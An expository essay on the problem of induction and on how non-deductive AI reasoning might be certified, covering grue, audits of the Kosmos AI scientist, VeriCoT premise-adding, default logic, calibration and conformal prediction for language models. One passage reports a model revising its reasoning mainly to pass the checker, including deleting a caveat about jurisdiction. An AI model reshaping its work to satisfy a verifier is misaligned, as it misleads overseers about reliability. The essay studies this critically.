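Which words have definitions that mention a date depends on the language, so banning such words would not reliably exclude "grue". An object is "bleen" if it is blue and someone observes it before 2030, or if it is green and nobody does. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before 2030, and otherwise bleen", so in their language the ban would exclude "green" instead.

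Unlike a valid argument, a good induction can turn into a bad one when a single non-logical word changes. A checker that looked only at form would have to approve both predictions about the emerald or neither. Goodman's example may also leave Hume's principle without content, since nature could be uniform in "grue" as easily as in "green". An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* says that the question of what distinguishes good inductions from bad ones in general "seems to have no rewarding general answer".

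### How often an AI scientist is right

People can still measure how often a system's ampliative inferences turn out well. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes an AI system that takes a dataset and a research objective, spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and searching the literature, and writes scientific reports. Expert scientists labelled 102 statements from three of these reports "supported" or "refuted" by doing their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that the system had cited.

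| Basis of the statement | Judged accurate | Counts that fit the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Synthesis means interpreting what the data and the literature show together. In one run, Kosmos analysed data on chemicals in the brains of cooled mice. Its estimates for the 15 main chemicals were almost identical to those of the scientists who had collected the data. Kosmos then concluded that the brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, rather than making them from scratch. But the dataset contained only the amount of each chemical, not how fast cells were producing it. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data could not definitively rule out new production.

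It is plausible that Kosmos becomes less reliable as its conclusions go further beyond its evidence, but the table is only thin evidence of this. If the synthesis statements had been as accurate as the others, about 16 of the 19 would have been right, only five more than actually were. The result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent, and statements from the same report may share errors. Many of the authors, including the first two, work for Edison Scientific, which developed Kosmos, and they chose which reports were representative. This is a reason to be cautious about the overall accuracy, but it gives them no obvious motive to exaggerate the gap between synthesis statements and the others.

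The gap may not be due to the ampliative step. A synthesis can inherit mistakes from the analysis and the literature it combines. If it needed one statement of each kind, and their errors were independent, both would be right about 70 per cent of the time (0.855 × 0.821). The labels also meant different things, because scientists could support a data statement by reproducing a calculation but had to judge whether an interpretation was correct.

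Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, audited three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation and cancer by comparing them with random genes. One hypothesis named two genes, CDO1 and OGT, whose activity before irradiation supposedly predicted how strongly breast cancer cells would respond. Across 16 cell lines, CDO1's activity had a correlation of 0.70 with the response, and only 0.39 per cent of random genes did as well. For OGT the correlation was 0.23, which 34 per cent of random genes equalled or beat. A test of validity would reject both claims, so it could not show that the evidence for CDO1 was stronger.

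Of the other hypotheses, Nusrat and Nusrat judged one uncertain and one false. The false one relied on only four cell lines, and the correlation ran in the wrong direction. Even the result for CDO1 is less impressive than it looks, because the audit reused the data in which Kosmos had found the gene. If 39 in 10,000 genes do as well as CDO1, a program that searches thousands of genes can easily find one by chance.

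### Every inference as a deduction

Deductivists think the problem rests on a mistake, because they regard the diagnosis and the forecast as deductions with an unstated premise. Arkoudas and Batzoglou make a sympathetic case for this position without fully endorsing it. They cite the argumentation theorist Leo Groarke, who holds that all reasoning in natural language is deductive, and the philosopher of science Alan Musgrave, who writes that "deductive logic is the only logic that we have or need".

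People leave out premises even in mathematics. If a field measures 6 metres by 23, a pupil will answer that its area is 138 square metres. Strictly, this doesn't follow until someone adds the definition of a rectangle and the formula for its area. Nobody concludes that the pupil was using induction, so a deductivist can ask why a doctor who leaves medical premises unstated should be any different.

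Arkoudas and Batzoglou extend the argument to statistics, where the leap from observed to unobserved cases seems hardest to avoid. Their example is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Suppose the shop had 2, 5 and 5 returns in months when it sold 100, 200 and 300 kettles, and wants a forecast for a month in which it sells 400. Regression chooses the line that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. If s is sales in hundreds, that line is

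returns = 1 + 1.5s,

which gives 7 returns when s = 4. Anyone who accepts the data and the rule for choosing a line can deduce both the line and the number 7. With further premises, such as that past and future months are independent draws from the same source, mathematicians can also deduce limits on how large the error is likely to be. The only uncertainty left is whether these premises are true, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that every deduction leaves that question open.

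This is a strong argument, but the shop wanted to know how many kettles will come back, and it can deduce only that the line gives 7. To deduce that there will be 7 returns, it would need the premise that returns always fall exactly on the line. That premise is false for all three months so far, in which the line gives 2.5, 4 and 5.5. The deductivist must either add a false premise or accept a weaker conclusion than the forecast. Many would accept the weaker conclusion and say that a careful forecaster never claimed more. But to decide how many kettles to order, the shop must still use the number on the line to infer what to expect next month.

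### What an added premise costs

It is always possible to find a premise that makes an argument valid. If P stands for the stated premises and C for the conclusion, "if P, then C" will do. The argument from the patient's birthday becomes:

- The patient was born on a Tuesday.
- If the patient was born on a Tuesday, the patient has influenza.
- So the patient has influenza.

Adding a premise also makes the diagnosis pass the definition. Since both arguments went from failing to passing, the definition still doesn't distinguish the good one from the bad one.

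An added premise also cannot make the conclusion any safer. Adams showed that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. So if a doctor is certain of the symptoms and gives influenza a probability of 70 per cent, she cannot give more than 70 per cent to any premise that makes her diagnosis a valid deduction. Her doubt about the inference becomes an equal or greater doubt about the premise. More general premises are usually even less probable. "Everyone with these symptoms in an influenza season has influenza" would make the argument valid, but it is false.

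Deductivists can reply that adding premises makes the doubtful assumption explicit. Suppose the doctor adds that the patient has either influenza or a certain other virus, and does not have the other virus. The diagnosis of influenza then follows, and she can order a test for the other virus. If the test comes back positive, she knows which premise to give up. This is an advantage over an argument with an unexplained gap, because colleagues can dispute a stated premise and look for evidence about it.

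The advantage depends on having a reason to believe the premise other than wanting the conclusion. "If the patient was born on a Tuesday, the patient has influenza" is explicit, but nobody has reason to believe it. In their paper on safety and provability, Kang and Kim require people to fix a formal system before choosing a statement to prove in it. Otherwise people could pick axioms to suit the statement, and every statement would be trivially assured. The same precaution makes sense for added premises. But the doctor still has to infer that her test is reliable from the fact that it was right about earlier patients, and Hume questioned inferences of this kind.

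### Facts that support an induction

The philosopher of science John Norton agrees with deductivists that inductions depend on background facts, but he does not think those facts turn them into deductions. *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (2025) explains his "material theory of induction" with a pair of examples about melting points:

- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C. So all samples of bismuth do.
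- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C. So all samples of wax do.

The arguments have the same form, but only the one about bismuth is good. Bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally have the same melting point, whereas "wax" names many different mixtures. Because "generally" allows exceptions, the fact about elements supports the conclusion about bismuth without guaranteeing it, so the argument is still invalid. Norton believes that the strength of an induction always comes from facts about its subject, and that no theory of induction holds universally, including the Bayesian one, which measures support by probabilities.

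This suggests an answer to Goodman. What we know about minerals gives us reason to expect that newly found emeralds will look like the old ones, and no reason to expect a change of colour in 2030. A checker would need to know some mineralogy to see this.

The philosopher Elliott Sober uses the idea of local assumptions to criticise Hume. Every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature, just as everyone has a mother but no one woman is everyone's mother. If the inference about bismuth relies on chemistry, and the chemistry relies on other observations and assumptions, then nobody has to argue in a circle.

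These assumptions need support too. Norton says that they often come from earlier inductions, which relied on still earlier facts. Sober himself accepts that the demand for justification returns at each stage, so an endless regress replaces Hume's circle. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling than the circle, because no single, untestable assumption about the world has to support everything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this settles the matter, but they find the local view closer to how research works. A chemist defending the claim about bismuth, for example, would talk about elements and hardly mention the uniformity of nature.

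They apply the same idea to machine learning. Many standard algorithms take both data and a model, which represents the user's assumptions about the problem. In one standard method, the user supplies a set of candidate rules and the algorithm picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. A perverse method could pick the one that makes the most. With enough independent samples, the standard method comes close to the best rule in the set and the perverse one to the worst. The user therefore has a good reason to prefer the standard method, even though no method succeeds everywhere. But this reason is conditional on the set of rules. If the set contains no good rule, the method will not find one, and the user has to defend the choice of set on other grounds.

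### Sampling assumptions as axioms

The guarantees for regression, and for the method that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes, require the data to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning independent draws from a single source. In *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, Kim and Kang (2026) object to treating this assumption as an axiom. They call a derivation "proper" if it starts only from axioms, definitions and recorded observations, and "mere" if it also uses a general assumption about the data that doesn't follow from these. An i.i.d. assumption covers data that nobody has collected yet, so no finite record entails it.

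They also argue that the i.i.d. assumption is circular when a program is trying to learn a true probability. Suppose the program is estimating the probability of rain tomorrow. Rain can fall whether that probability is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, so a single day's weather does not reveal it. The program could count rainy days in the past, but this helps only if those days had the same probability of rain as tomorrow. Picking out such days requires the probabilities the program is trying to learn. The i.i.d. assumption avoids this problem by taking for granted that all the days have the same probability.

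"Circular" seems too strong. Someone who assumes that a coin has a fixed bias has not assumed what the bias is, and can learn a lot about it from a thousand tosses. People can also look for evidence against the assumption, for instance by checking whether rain has become more common over the years. But Kim and Kang are right that the assumption adds something the record does not contain. They also note that the guarantee deduced from the assumption holds whatever the data are, so the data don't justify that guarantee.

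Kim and Kang's own example of a proper derivation shows how demanding their standard is. People have used a finite number of words and sentences up to any given date, so an ideal machine with access to all of them could calculate the exact probability of a given sentence among them. But this calculation is not ampliative, because it only summarises a complete record. Kim and Kang acknowledge that it does not cover sentences that nobody has used, which language models deal with all the time.

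They also point out that forecasts have nothing comparable to the kernel that checks a proof. If a program gives a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, no derivation from axioms and definitions alone can confirm that figure, and tomorrow's weather will not show whether it was right either.

### Letting a language model supply the premises

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, built a program that does roughly what deductivists recommend. It goes through a language model's chain of thought and tries to make each step valid by adding premises:

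1. A language model translates the step into a formula.
2. A solver compares the formula with everything accepted so far. The step passes if it follows and fails if it contradicts something.
3. If neither is the case, the language model suggests premises, which it can take from the question, from a document supplied with it, or from common sense. The program discards any that contradict what it has already accepted.
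4. If the remaining premises make the step follow, it passes and the program adds them to a list. If they don't, the program reports the step as "ungrounded".

A chain of reasoning passes only if every step does. In one example, the question states that Charlie was born in 2005, and the model infers that he is at most 18 in 2023. That doesn't follow from his birth year by logic alone, so the program adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year.

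Feng and colleagues tested the program on logic puzzles from ProofWriter, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and questions about US tax law from SARA. They ran it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2, a 2024 model that is far behind current ones, and compared it with a version that did not add premises.

| Questions | Chains that passed without added premises | Chains that passed with added premises | Right answers among chains that passed with premises | Right answers among all chains |
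|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 3.3% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 2.9% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 0.6% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Hardly any chains passed as written, but many more passed once the program could add premises. This fits the deductivist claim that people and models leave a lot unstated. But the increase doesn't measure how much common sense the chains relied on, because many added premises restate facts from the question or document. The two versions also used different checks. Without added premises, steps based on documents or background knowledge only had to be consistent with the rest, while inferences had to follow.

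Feng and colleagues call the fourth column precision. It measures how often chains that passed led to the right answer, not how often their premises were true. On ProofWriter, passing is clearly a good sign that the answer is right. On BioASQ, chains that passed were right only about three percentage points more often than chains in general, and with roughly 86 passing chains, the difference could easily be chance. The gain on SARA comes from even fewer chains. Even with added premises, most chains failed on each of the three datasets, including many that had reached the right answer.

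The solver checks only whether the premises are enough to support the conclusion. Feng and colleagues note that the program could list "the sky is purple" as a premise, so they added an optional stage in which a language model judges the premises. The judge compares premises attributed to a document with its text, but it has no source for common-sense premises and decides only whether they are acceptable in context. On SARA, it accepted 94 per cent of the premises from the text and 84 per cent of those from common sense. A language model also wrote the premises, so the judge may share its mistaken beliefs. The translations into formulas can also be wrong, so a chain of reasoning that passes may not mean what its formulas mean.

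Sometimes an added premise exposes a mistake. One BioASQ chain was an argument that certain channels in cell membranes could deliver drugs. It went from the claim that the channels let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass, to the conclusion that large therapeutic molecules could pass through them. The program added the common-sense premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and the solver found a contradiction. A reader who didn't know how heavy these molecules are could easily have missed the mistake.

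When a chain failed, Feng and colleagues also gave the model feedback on the error and had it revise its reasoning. The share of chains that passed rose to 60.1 per cent on ProofWriter, 33.4 per cent on BioASQ and 25.2 per cent on SARA. The share of correct answers hardly changed, falling by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA. The revisions mostly made the arguments acceptable to the program without making the answers much more reliable.

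One of the revised chains concerned whether a section of tax law applied to the job of a farm worker called Bob. The original chain included a remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications", because the extract from the law did not mention geographical limits. The program could not translate a possibility into its logic, so the chain failed. The model then deleted the remark, and the chain passed. The remark may not have mattered to the answer, but it was the only step that mentioned a limit to what the extract could show.

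## Can a statistical guarantee replace necessity?

A doctor treating a patient for influenza doesn't need every patient with the same symptoms to have it. It may be enough that such patients normally do, or that nine in ten do. Logicians and statisticians have precisely defined several weaker standards of this kind. Each provides a guarantee that holds only under an assumption about the world.

### Truth in the most normal cases

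An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case where its premises are true. In default logics, the conclusion need only be true in the most normal of those cases. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor study statements of the form "if A, normally B". Their models order states of affairs by how normal they are, and "if A, normally B" holds in a model if B is true in all the most normal states where A is true.

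Consider a model with three states, listed from most to least normal:

1. Tweety is a bird that flies and is not a penguin.
2. Tweety is a penguin, and so a bird, and does not fly.
3. Tweety is a penguin, and so a bird, and flies.

Tweety flies in state 1, the most normal state in which Tweety is a bird, so "if Tweety is a bird, normally Tweety flies" holds. The most normal state in which Tweety is a penguin is state 2, where Tweety does not fly, so learning that Tweety is a penguin reverses the conclusion. This violates monotonicity, the classical rule that adding premises never removes a conclusion.

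Kraus and colleagues wanted to know which rules survive. Their central system, called P, has six.

| Rule | Given | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | nothing | If A, normally A |
| Left logical equivalence | A and B are logically equivalent; if A, normally C | If B, normally C |
| Right weakening | B entails C; if A, normally B | If A, normally C |
| Cut | If A, normally B; if A and B, normally C | If A, normally C |
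| Cautious monotonicity | If A, normally B; if A, normally C | If A and B, normally C |
| Or | If A, normally C; if B, normally C | If A or B, normally C |

Cautious monotonicity lets people add a premise they already expected to be true and keep their other conclusions. If we expect rain tonight and expect the horse Fireball to win tomorrow's race, we should still expect Fireball to win after it rains. Kraus and colleagues prove that a set of "normally" statements obeys all six rules exactly when some model of this kind generates it.

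The system must also exclude the familiar rules of transitivity and contraposition. Transitivity would let us infer "penguins normally fly" from "penguins are normally birds" and "birds normally fly". Contraposition would let us infer "penguins are normally not birds" from "birds are normally not penguins". Adding either rule would restore monotonicity.

"Normally" does not mean "with high probability" here, because a threshold such as 90 per cent would violate both the cut rule and cautious monotonicity. By the cut rule, a conclusion is as secure as the assumptions behind it, however long the chain. But if B has a probability of 90 per cent given A, and C has a probability of 90 per cent given A and B, then C could have a probability of only 81 per cent given A. After ten such steps the figure could be 35 per cent. Cautious monotonicity fails when, for example, B is true in nine of ten equally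 likely cases, C is true in nine, and both are true in eight. C is then true in only eight of the nine B cases, or 89 per cent, which is below the threshold.

A default logic therefore guarantees that the conclusion is true if the stated defaults are right and the case at hand is as normal as the premises allow. A program can check whether a conclusion follows from the defaults, but the six rules in the table don't test whether the defaults are right. For example, a model in which people born on a Tuesday normally have influenza satisfies all six.

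### Inductive strength as a conditional probability

Another proposal is to measure the strength of an argument by the probability of its conclusion given its premises. A valid argument with possible premises scores 1, and other arguments can score anything from 0 to 1. If C is the conclusion and E is the evidence, Bayes' theorem gives

P(C | E) = P(E | C)P(C) / [P(E | C)P(C) + P(E | not C)P(not C)].

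The formula requires the prior, P(C), which is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence. Suppose that 80 per cent of the clinic's influenza patients have the fever, cough and aches, and so do 10 per cent of its other patients. In winter, when perhaps 30 per cent of all its patients have influenza, the probability that a patient with these symptoms has it is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or 77 per cent. In summer, when perhaps 3 per cent have it, the probability is only 20 per cent.

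The clinic can estimate its prior from its records, but nobody can look up how often hypotheses like the one Kosmos proposed about cooled mouse brains turn out to be true. Two scientists could therefore start from very different priors and both reason correctly. Further evidence would usually bring them closer. If the clinic adds a laboratory test that is 50 times as likely to be positive in influenza patients as in others with the same symptoms, a positive result raises the 77 per cent probability to 99 per cent and the 20 per cent probability to 93 per cent.

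Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, in *Prior to Trust*, apply this to confidence in AI systems. They imagine a program that identifies wolves in pictures and has passed its tests. It labels both a wolf and a Siberian husky as wolves. Someone who knows only the test results accepts both labels, while an experienced dog trainer rejects the husky's label, although she agrees that the program is generally reliable. Petrolo and colleagues call the first attitude frequentist, because it relies on how often the program was right in tests, and the second Bayesian, because it also relies on what the trainer believed beforehand. But the trainer can also recognise the husky in the picture, so her disagreement comes partly from evidence about this particular output and not just from different prior beliefs.

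A conditional probability applies to a single inference, which is what the doctor wants. But anyone who certifies the inference has to state the prior, and a user with a different prior can reject the result without making a mistake.

### Calibrated but uninformative

People can check a program's probabilities against what happens, instead of asking where those probabilities come from. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a probability of 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

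Three programs each estimate the probability of influenza for the same 100 patients, 30 of whom turn out to have it. A program's Brier score is the average squared difference between its estimate and the outcome, which is 1 for patients with influenza and 0 for the rest. Lower scores are better.

| Program | Forecasts | Calibrated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 30% for everyone | yes | 0.21 |
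| Discriminating | 90% for 20 patients, of whom 18 have influenza; 15% for the other 80, of whom 12 have it | yes | 0.12 |
| Overconfident | 99% for the same 20 patients and 1% for the same 80 | no | 0.137 |

For the uniform program, each of the 30 influenza patients contributes (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 and each of the other 70 contributes 0.3² = 0.09. The total is 14.7 + 6.3 = 21, and dividing by 100 gives 0.21.

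The uniform program is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor can't use it to decide whom to treat. A weather forecast that gives the long-run average every day has the same problem. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, call someone who forecasts this way the climatological forecaster. They therefore recommend choosing the sharpest, or most definite, forecasts among those that are calibrated. By that standard the discriminating program is the best of the three.

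The Brier score rewards both qualities at once. If the true probability of an event is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when q = p. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by giving the probability they believe, which is why statisticians call this a proper scoring rule. But a good score doesn't show that the forecasts are calibrated. The overconfident program scores much better than the uniform one, even though 12 of the 80 patients it gave a 1 per cent chance of having influenza had it.

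Evidence on how well leading models' confidence matches their accuracy is limited and not encouraging. Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked models to fill gaps in proofs made up of equations and to state how confident they were in their answers. They grouped the answers by stated confidence, compared each group's confidence with its share of right answers, and averaged the differences. Many models were badly calibrated, most often because they were overconfident, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou concluded that simply accepting answers above some confidence level would be unreliable. This is one narrow task, and the models they tested are no longer the strongest. Their measure is also flawed, because the uniform program would get a perfect score on it.

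### Conformal prediction with 99 cases

Even if a program's probabilities are wrong, a clinic can use them to produce lists of diagnoses that contain the right one at a chosen rate. This method is called conformal prediction, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes its most common version. Suppose the clinic accepts a 10 per cent error rate and has 99 earlier patients with confirmed diagnoses, none of whom were in the program's training data.

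1. For each of the 99 patients, the clinic takes the probability that the program gave to the correct diagnosis and subtracts it from 1. A high score means that the program was badly wrong.
2. It sorts the scores and finds the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of cases and α is the error rate. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Say it is 0.7.
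3. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 30 per cent. If the program gives influenza 55 per cent, COVID-19 35 per cent and a cold 10 per cent, the list is influenza and COVID-19.

The new patient's list contains the correct diagnosis exactly when the score of that diagnosis is no higher than the threshold. To see how often this happens, add the new score to the 99 old ones and sort all 100. If the new score lands in one of the first 90 places, at most 89 old scores are below it, so it doesn't exceed the 90th smallest. If it lands in one of the last ten, at least 90 old scores are below it, and it does. When the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places, the list is therefore right with a probability of 90/100. (This ignores ties, which can only help.)

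"Equally likely" assumes exchangeability, which means every ordering of the 100 cases was equally probable. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but patients from two seasons generally aren't, so a clinic that calibrated its threshold in winter loses the guarantee in summer.

The proof holds however bad the program is. If its scores were random numbers, the lists would still be right 90 per cent of the time, but they would have to be long, and they would be no shorter for easy patients than for hard ones. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the usefulness of the lists depends mostly on the scores. With eight or fewer cases, the position in step 2 would be higher than the number of scores, so the clinic would have to list every diagnosis to keep the guarantee.

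### Averages over unequal groups

The 90 per cent is an average over all patients. If the lists are right for 95 per cent of one group, which makes up four fifths of patients, and for 70 per cent of the rest, the overall rate is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 per cent. The guarantee holds, but 30 per cent of patients in the smaller group get a wrong list.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a more extreme example, in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95 per cent of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Patients would reasonably prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them. Earlier work had shown that, without further assumptions, no method can provide one when predicting measurements such as blood pressure, unless its predictions are too wide to be useful. When patients' features vary continuously,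 there may be no earlier patient who matches the new one exactly, so the data can't rule out that patients with exactly those features have unusual outcomes.

A less ambitious aim is 95 per cent accuracy in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. The clinic could achieve this by aiming for 99.5 per cent accuracy overall, because a group of that size with more than 5 per cent errors would push the overall error rate above 0.5 per cent. But the predictions would be much vaguer. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can make them substantially more precise if the guarantee has to cover every possible group of that size.

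The clinic can get a separate 90 per cent guarantee for a group, such as patients under 25, if it names the group in advance and has enough patients in it to calibrate a separate threshold. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) describes a similar method that varies the threshold with features of the question. The method made language models' results more reliable within subgroups.

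### Filtering a language model's claims

A language model usually writes its answer freely instead of choosing from a short list. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) adapted the method by splitting an answer into separate claims, scoring each one, and deleting those that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, they took questions whose answers people had checked and found, for each question, the lowest threshold that removed every false claim. They then picked one of these values by the same counting rule as the clinic's. The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least, say, 80 per cent, all the remaining claims in a new answer are correct.

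They tested this on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections.

| Questions | GPT-4 answers that were entirely correct | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 30% | 80% |
| Questions that people typed into Google | 78% | 93% |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 95% |

Filtering the biographies removed about half of their claims. For example, it removed the date and place of birth and a statement about award nominations from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, but kept his work for *The Globe and Mail*. The gain on the Google questions required removing about a quarter of the claims. In mathematics, removing about a tenth of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

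The scores came from GPT-4 itself. Mohri and Hashimoto asked it how confident it was in each claim, and also had it write five more answers and count how many repeated the claim. The counts worked particularly well.

Their guarantee averages over possible sets of calibration questions as well as over new questions. When they repeatedly split their 50 questions at random, using half to set the threshold and half to test it, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A company that aimed for 80 per cent and calibrated only once, on so few questions, could easily end up near 70 per cent.

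### Chains of dependent steps

Filtering claims one at a time can remove steps that an argument needs. In one geometry problem, GPT-4 calculated the slope of a line in two ways and set the results equal. The filter deleted one of the calculations but kept the equation that relied on it. Every remaining claim was true, but a reader could no longer see where the equation came from.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, require each claim to be deducible from the earlier claims, the question and an agreed body of knowledge. They had GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims depend on which. Their program deletes a claim whenever it has deleted something the claim depends on. It sets its threshold for deleting claims using problems where people have judged each claim, assuming the claims it depends on are true. To test the results,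 people also judged whole chains of steps.

When 90 per cent of the filtered solutions to competition mathematics problems were coherent in this sense, they kept close to 80 per cent of the original claims, and when 85 per cent were coherent, they kept nearly 90 per cent. On a second attempt, GPT-4's error rate on these problems fell from 28 per cent to 10 per cent when it completed solutions that the coherent method had filtered for a 5 per cent error rate, but only to 26 per cent when it completed solutions from the claim-by-claim filter.

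A coherent solution can still be incomplete. At the 10 per cent error rate, only 64 per cent of the error-free solutions contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the older filter. A chain of true statements unrelated to the question would also meet the definition, although the models always tried to answer the question.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues deliberately leave "deducible" undefined, because a step that is immediate for a mathematician may not be for a schoolchild. The guarantee is therefore that, if the graphs are right, people like the annotators would accept the whole chain about 90 per cent of the time. The method still relies on the idea that one claim follows from others. It estimates how often people judge that relation to hold, whereas a proof checker would test a formal version of it each time.

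### When the cases stop being exchangeable

Several tests from 2026 show how much these methods depend on the calibration data matching the data they are applied to. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, filtered answers from models that had a reference text. When they set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from the small model Qwen3-4B, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most noticeably in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones.

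The guarantee held again once false claims were added to the calibration data too, but the threshold became so strict that many more answers were left empty. An empty answer contains no false claims, so the usual measure counts it as correct. Chen and colleagues propose reporting how many answers still contain any claims and how many contain enough to answer the question. The filter can't improve either figure, because it only deletes claims.

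The guarantee can fail even if the model and the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models and changed only two settings that companies often adjust: how coarsely the computer rounds the model's internal numbers to save memory, and the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely answers. In one experiment on difficult multiple-choice questions, they set a target of 90 per cent, kept the deployment settings fixed and varied the calibration settings.

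| Settings used for calibration | Share of lists that contained the right answer |
|---|---|
| Same as in use | 90.2% |
| Different, on average | 63.9% |
| Different, worst case | 50.8% |

The largest failures came at low temperatures. Lowering the temperature makes a model's probabilities more extreme, so when its top answer is wrong, the right answer gets a probability close to zero. A threshold calibrated at a higher temperature then leaves the right answer off the list. The effect varied widely between models and collections of questions, and under some mismatches the lists contained the right answer more often than the target rate. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately for each combination of settings and using the highest threshold. This makes the lists of answers longer, and the guarantee holds only for the combinations that were calibrated.

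### What a run of successes shows

The simplest statistical guarantee comes from testing a system many times and finding no failures. Suppose that each test is an independent draw from the cases the system will meet, and that the system fails on a share p of them. The chance that n tests produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 tests without a failure, people can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000 tests without a failure, and for one in a million they need about three million.

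The 95 per cent figure describes the testing method. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent or more, a run of 300 successes would happen at most 5 per cent of the time. The figure isn't the probability that this system's failure rate is below 1 per cent. Calculating that probability would again require a prior.

Clark and Katz's method for certifying translations was right on all of the more than 20,000 puzzle questions it answered. If those questions were independent draws, the bound would put its error rate below 0.015 per cent. But the questions within each collection resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than 20,000 independent ones. The bound also doesn't apply to an airline's refund policy, which doesn't come from the same source as the puzzles.

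A system that has passed 300 tests might still fail on every case of a kind that the tests never included. If such cases make up 5 per cent of those it later handles, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent. More tests of the old kind could lower this limit only to 5 per cent.

Selecting the best result also invalidates the guarantee. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 4.9 per cent chance of passing 300 tests in a row. A developer who tries 20 such systems on separate sets of tests has a 63 per cent chance that at least one passes every test. If the developer publishes only that result, readers will overestimate the system's reliability.

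### No free lunch

These guarantees are compatible with Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all programs that learn from data do equally well on average over every possible pattern of answers. Data alone therefore can't make one method of prediction better than another, but the theorems don't show that all methods are equally good in practice because, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald pointed out, taking that average amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

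Conformal prediction's 90 per cent guarantee holds even if every pattern of yes-or-no answers is equally probable, because the answers then behave like tosses of a fair coin, which are exchangeable. But a list with only one answer is right half the time, so the program has to list both "yes" and "no" for at least 80 per cent of inputs to reach 90 per cent. A program can therefore meet a target error rate without any information about the subject, but it can give informative answers at that rate only if the subject has patterns and the program's scores reflect them.

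### A deduction about a procedure

The reasoning behind the clinic's lists is itself a valid argument:

- Every ordering of the 99 old scores and the new one was equally probable, and there are no ties.
- The threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 old scores.
- So the probability that the new patient's list contains the correct diagnosis was 90 per cent.

The bound from tests without failures has the same structure, but it assumes independent draws instead of exchangeability. So statistical guarantees still depend on necessary truth preservation, because their proofs rely on it to get from an assumption about the world to a rate of success. Kim and Kang's objection to treating independent draws as an axiom also applies to exchangeability, because no record of past patients entails that the next one will be exchangeable with them.

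The argument's conclusion is about a procedure that includes choosing the calibration cases, setting the threshold and drawing a new patient. "This patient has influenza or COVID-19" doesn't follow from it, so a doctor who draws that conclusion is making an ampliative inference. She may also know that the lists are right for 70 per cent of patients under 25 and 93 per cent of patients without other illnesses. If the patient is 22 and otherwise healthy, he belongs to both groups, and neither guarantee determines which figure she should use for him.

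Sometimes she can even be certain that a list is wrong. If the program gives four diagnoses a probability of 25 per cent each, none reaches the required 30 per cent, and the list is empty. An empty list can't contain the correct diagnosis, yet the clinic's 90 per cent guarantee still holds, because it allows for one wrong list in ten.

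## Should non-deductive inferences be certified, and by what standard?

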